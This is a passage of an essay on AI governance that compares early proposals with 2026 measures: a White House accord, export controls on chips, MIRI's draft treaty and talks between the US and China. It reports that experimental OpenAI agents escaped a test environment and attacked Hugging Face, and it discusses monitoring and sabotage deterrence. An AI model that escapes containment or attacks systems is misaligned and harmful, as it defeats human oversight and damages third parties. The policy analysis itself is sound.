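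Hibbard put the burden of proof on the designers, whereas today's assessors have to find faults themselves, within a few weeks or months and with the documents the company lets them see. But they can tell the public what they find, which Hibbard never mentioned letting his inspectors do. In this respect they are closer to the informal pressure that Yudkowsky preferred in 2001, which also depended on the developer's consent.

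There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Earlier in 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's models, with six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often lacked key details or were wrong. Hibbard had expected that people would one day need AIs to check other AIs, but he assumed the checkers would be safe and competent by then.

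### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a review by the board of directors.

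CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House set deadlines at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also gives January as the date for the standards. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

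Nobody has a stated duty to enforce the accord. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. A few days later he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gives the task force a role in enforcing the accord, and added that Trump had ruled out federal regulation even though some industry leaders had asked for it.

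The accord has more weight than the Foresight Guidelines because six of the most important companies signed it in front of the president, who can cause problems for them. But their obligations to him last only as long as he stays interested.

The task force could lead to binding rules. It has 120 days to report, until around the beginning of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter proposes considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Some members of Congress want to go further and require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits.

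California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because experimental OpenAI models had got out of a test environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that it is strengthening its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

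California is using old laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance to seek a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the state wins, a judge could have more power over the laboratory's work than any of the assessors. Yudkowsky had doubted that a court could ever verify that an AI was Friendly. This court faces easier questions, such as whether the company isolated its test machines and monitored its agents, which engineers can testify about without understanding the models' goals.

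A lawsuit still comes only after an accident, and it works only if someone is left to sue. The Hugging Face attack also shows why it matters whether a rule applies before release, since experimental models caused it.

### Controls on chips

Export rules set a limit on single chips, as Hibbard's draft did. Since October 2022 the United States has generally required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. To decide which chips count, officials multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The main limit is a score of 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, a chip reaches the limit at 300 trillion operations per second, which is 300 to 3,000 times the limit Hibbard had in mind.

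The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, because slow connections make a large cluster much less useful. Hibbard's plan to keep chips out of large clusters working on "tightly coupled" problems relied on the same fact. Nvidia responded to the rule by making the H800, a version of the H100 with connections slow enough to fall below the limit, for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department dropped the connection test in 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought H800s, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, which stayed below the EU's threshold.

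Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules did little to prevent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the new rule depends on who will use the computing power, it comes closer to Hibbard's idea of certified server centres. Its purpose is different, however, because Hibbard wanted to restrict every unlicensed builder, while American developers can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

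Hibbard's idea of certificate-checking chips has reappeared in policy research. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), describes two designs, whose functions Hibbard had wanted to combine in one chip. Under "offline licensing", a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence for it. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

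These mechanisms remain proposals, and a chip's owner would have years to look for a way around them. Nvidia has rejected built-in "kill switches", arguing that hackers and hostile governments could also use them. Although Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter, its argument has merit, since a single flaw could let an attacker turn off computers in hospitals and banks. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require only a way to verify an exported chip's location. That would help against smuggling but would not reveal what anyone was training.

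### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Hibbard's strictest option was a government project with a monopoly on powerful learning machines. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Unlike Hibbard, who had wanted to restrain companies, the commission wanted to speed them up because of competition with China. It proposed funding leading AI and data centre companies through long government contracts.

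Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice such a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. The Manhattan Project could be hidden in the desert during a war, but satellites can now see a large data centre and its power supply. Hibbard's monopoly would have had the same problem, whatever its purpose.

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to combine national supercomputers, federal scientific data and research facilities into one AI platform. According to Diena.lt's *Trumpas steigia „Genesis Mission“, kad paspartintų DI grindžiamus mokslinius tyrimus*, the department had 60 days to list 20 scientific challenges, in fields including nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and nine months to show progress on at least one. The order calls for partnerships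 with private companies and takes nothing away from them. It promotes the use of AI in science and does not require anyone to stop building AI.

A government monopoly would also be far harder to afford than in 2003. Hibbard expected 1 per cent of the US federal budget to be enough to outspend any outlaw. That budget has since grown to about $7 trillion, so 1 per cent is now about $70 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. A government that wanted the lead would now have to take over the companies' machines or spend several times what Hibbard expected.

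### Descent from the early texts

The AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 do not mention Hibbard, though laws seldom name their intellectual sources. The resemblance more likely arose because people who want to regulate AI face the same facts. Computing power is one of the few things outsiders can measure about an AI project, and only a few factories make the best chips. Hibbard's email was also hard to come across, and even Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey did not cite it.

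The people who designed the newer arrangements have pointed to other precedents. Anthropic referred to bank examiners, and Clayton cited the way the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out risk models with the finance industry.

There is stronger evidence that Bostrom's early work influenced later rules, because the connection can be traced through people and institutions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worked out what governments should care about more if superintelligence is coming. They warned that developers in a race might refuse to accept delays for safety tests, and suggested that a world in danger might need central control of a technology or monitoring good enough to catch misuse in time. When discussing the size of the risk, they cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. All three belonged to the Governance of AI Program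 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005.

Several of the people Bostrom and colleagues thanked for comments went on to build the present institutions. Paul Christiano later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and METR began as a team inside a research centre he had founded. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. This doesn't prove that any particular rule came from an early text, and Bostrom and colleagues left the concrete policies for others to develop. But the concern that advanced AI might destroy humanity passed from the early authors to some of the people who now test the models.

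## International agencies, treaties and joint projects since 2023

Hughes had wanted agencies that could inspect laboratories in any country, because national rules don't apply abroad. Few governments showed interest until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led heads of state to discuss AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect them. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, noted that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported such a body, but found few attempts to draft anything concrete.

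### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the ideas then in circulation and described four possible bodies, each with precedents in other fields. The paper had eleven authors, including academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Body | Precedent | Functions | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Knowledge | Little research to summarise, and political pressure |
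| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | Standards, possibly inspecting | Keeping up with AI, and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Building AI and sharing it with poorer countries | Useful systems can also do harm |
| AI Safety Project | The physics laboratory CERN | Knowledge | Getting access to companies' models |

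Ho and colleagues left enforcement largely to states, which already controlled chip exports. They thought it would be very difficult to monitor AI adequately across major geopolitical divides.

They also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027, and an inspectorate that began with a handful of companies to watch would soon have hundreds.

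### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The IAEA shows how much inspection states will accept. It monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An AI inspectorate would count chips instead of uranium, and would then have to find out what the chips were doing. This is harder because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one.

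In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) saw two further problems. The permanent members of the Security Council all want to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they can agree on how to run the IAEA, but their interests in AI regulation differ. To judge whether a leading company's systems were safe, foreign inspectors would need to look closely at its methods, and would probably learn how to build the systems. The IAEA can only refer violations to the Security Council, so a similar agency for AI would face the same vetoes as Hughes's plan.

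### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

Trager and colleagues therefore proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments and leave most inspection of companies to them. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with regulators and companies.
2. Each government licenses the models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips.
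3. Data centres refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone who trains an advanced model.
4. The organisation checks whether each government's system works. A government without enough experts can ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.
5. Certified countries ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

To strengthen enforcement, the organisation could refuse to certify a country that had not written the trade bans into its own law. Violators would then be punished by default, so governments would need political will to lift the punishment rather than, as is usually the case, to impose it. Trager and colleagues cited evidence that agreements work best when their enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance law. Hughes had made a similar point about copyright treaties.

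Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the import ban because they cannot tell from inspecting a car which AI model was used in designing it. The plan also depends on the largest markets taking part, since most countries would struggle to stop buying products that contained American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues accepted that if one key market left, others might follow.

The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, thought such AI would need separate treatment. National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it surveyed, and that the rules for those fields are often secret. A government could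 therefore keep its certificate even if its defence ministry ran the country's most dangerous AI project.

Nobody has founded the proposed organisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours a milder scheme in which accredited private bodies certify AI systems and countries recognise one another's certificates. Companies would join because certified products could enter foreign markets more easily, but that incentive is weak for a secret project with nothing to sell.

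### One laboratory for the whole world

In 1962 Good imagined a single machine "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed something similar, an international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. They also proposed a limit on everyone else's training runs, and suggested setting it at 10²⁴ operations.

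Cloud computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Governments would verify one another's compliance, and later keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exports to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would move on to more powerful models only if it succeeded. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison.

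The plan is attractive because a laboratory without competitors is free to wait. Yudkowsky's controlled ascent had needed this freedom, but SIAI could not provide it. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a single laboratory might find fewer ideas than many independent ones, and suggested a small network of laboratories instead. They also worried that the single laboratory's discoveries could leak and make ordinary models more powerful.

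A laboratory with a monopoly would also have to restrain itself. Its staff would want to continue their work, its member states would be waiting for medicines and profits, and no rival laboratory would have the experience to question its proofs. *Taking control* (2023), which combined such a laboratory with a worldwide cap on computing, promised democratic oversight. But voters would have to rely on experts to judge the laboratory's work, and most of those experts would be its own employees.

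Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether such a ban was politically feasible, and no government has adopted the plan. The limit would now affect many more developers. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that regulation would do more harm than good and that a worldwide ban was close to impossible. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere and be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that defied the ban. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research at his organisation. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier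 AI development worldwide.

MIRI wrote in its April 2024 newsletter that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests in time. It had also become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time.

In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2008, MIRI had moved from a local strategy to a unanimous one, the kind he had called unworkable. It was hopeful about governments only compared with researchers, and according to the draft treaty, the political will does not exist. The larger change was that MIRI expected less from researchers, including its own, because a careful group that finishes first does not help if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe.

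The draft keeps Yudkowsky's old premise that officials cannot verify whether an AI is safe, but drops his earlier view that this is an argument against legal controls. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". They therefore want inspectors to count chips and check training methods, neither of which requires judging an AI's goals. This works only while advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips and stays out of reach of the lone hacker Yudkowsky had worried about.

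### What the draft treaty would forbid

A first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. Scher and colleagues published the longer version that November. They want the halt to last until AI development can proceed safely, possibly for decades.

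| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Adding more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Connecting chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored data centres |
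| Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Forbidden or closely supervised |

A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

The limit of 16 H100s restricts speed, as Hibbard's did. Together the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, only 16 times the figure Hibbard guessed in 2003. Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation, and 22 years later Yudkowsky's organisation proposed a similar one. The draft avoids a gap in Hibbard's version by also limiting the total number of operations. A hidden cluster just below the speed limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at its full rated speed, and about four at half that speed.

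### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared data centres and submit a list of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inside the data centres, they could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

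Research is much harder to inspect than chips, but Scher and colleagues included it because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. After five years of such progress, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 2.4 × 10²⁶. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggests that progress may be even faster, and that developers who are catching up with the leaders may need up to 60 times less computation each year.

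The draft would have officials interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds were critical. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Joy's oath could not do. Scher and colleagues admitted that a few people with ordinary computers might still work on a new approach without anyone noticing, so the draft only partly answers Yudkowsky's old objection.

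Another weakness is the council at the top. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. Anyone who suspected a hidden site could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the council would have to approve it, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by placing permanent inspectors at declared sites and forbidding countries to interfere with one another's spy satellites. The two council members could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, which might put off countries that are wary of both.

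### Threatening sabotage

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would let any party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, against a project aimed at superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. Bostrom set similar limits in 2002 but did not say who would judge whether an attacker kept to them. Under the draft, the council would decide this after the attack. Because the council's decisions must be unanimous, it could not rule against the United States or China while they were its only members.

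In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country trying to build superintelligence first loses control of the AI, its rivals may die with it, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

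The attacks would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres or their power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues thought defence impractical. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. They wanted countries to agree to build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified and make clear in advance what would provoke an attack. A country could also use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would let its rivals show they were only running ordinary services.

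The threat of force that Bostrom described was most credible against weak states. Hendrycks and colleagues had the United States and China in mind, and sabotage gives those countries options short of war. But it also lowers the threshold for attacking, because a government that would never bomb a rival's laboratory might well corrupt the rival's training data.

Deterrence also needs a line that everyone can recognise. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and its rivals have to judge how dangerous it is from stolen messages and electricity use. Covert sabotage may also go unnoticed because training is so unpredictable, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out. If the victims mistake sabotage for a software fault, it delays their project but does not deter the next one.

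*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warned that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security, which almost everyone recommends to prevent model theft, would thus weaken this form of deterrence. American and Chinese companies have kept training more powerful models since 2025, so the threat has not visibly slowed them.

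### The case against global control

Hendrycks and colleagues also argued against a moratorium. They said that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret and would continue too. This argument is persuasive against a voluntary pause. Scher and colleagues tried to answer it with inspectors and the threat of force, so the two proposals are more alike than their titles suggest.

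Another objection is that only some countries might pause. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expected the two powers to bring in nearly every other country through pressure, sanctions and access to chips. But Bostrom had pointed out that a treaty that needs every capable country gives each of them bargaining power.

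Global control could also become oppressive, because it would centralise computing and put researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues replied that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company might control the most powerful technology. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the treaty would put researchers under surveillance long before it prevented any harm.

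Whether these burdens are worth accepting depends on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform humans at every task. The other 62 per cent gave a lower figure or none, though many of them might still think the risk too high.

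People can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still disagree about what to do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book step by step. It concluded that they argue far less fully for two of the claims they need, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues do argue against delay, because each year there are more chips to find and the algorithms improve. They add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must monitor how people use it as well as what they train.

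### What governments have set up

Governments have made the most progress on the first of Ho and colleagues' four models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they commissioned an expert review of the risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, chaired it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss AI policy.

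In November 2024, national AI safety institutes formed an international network that develops and compares methods for testing models. China was not among the ten founding members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommended a treaty that would let the institutes audit the most powerful models and pause their development, but the network does not have these powers.

In July 2025, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China wants it to coordinate AI rules and share the technology with developing countries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes it as an emerging institution.

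| Arrangement | Functions |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Knowledge |
| UN scientific panel | Knowledge |
| UN Global Dialogue | None directly, though it could lead to standards |
| Network of national institutes | Knowledge, and standards for testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Standards and shared knowledge, as China proposed it |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange of knowledge, and possibly standards later |

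None of them inspects a laboratory, enforces a rule or builds advanced AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which would have to lead MIRI's treaty, began regular talks on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start the dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments have an interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said was one aim of the talks.

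*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first dialogue took place around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September. During the visit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. A channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and each government needed to know whether the attack was deliberate.

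Trump ruled out anything like a halt, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the country led China by at least a year and saw no reason to share its work. His reluctance is a more immediate obstacle to a treaty than China's. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures expressed willingness to cooperate on governing AI. Such statements are easy to make, and nobody has tested them by offering mutual inspections.

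The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

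The most specific commitment concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Chinese news agency reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The new American rule on licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting.
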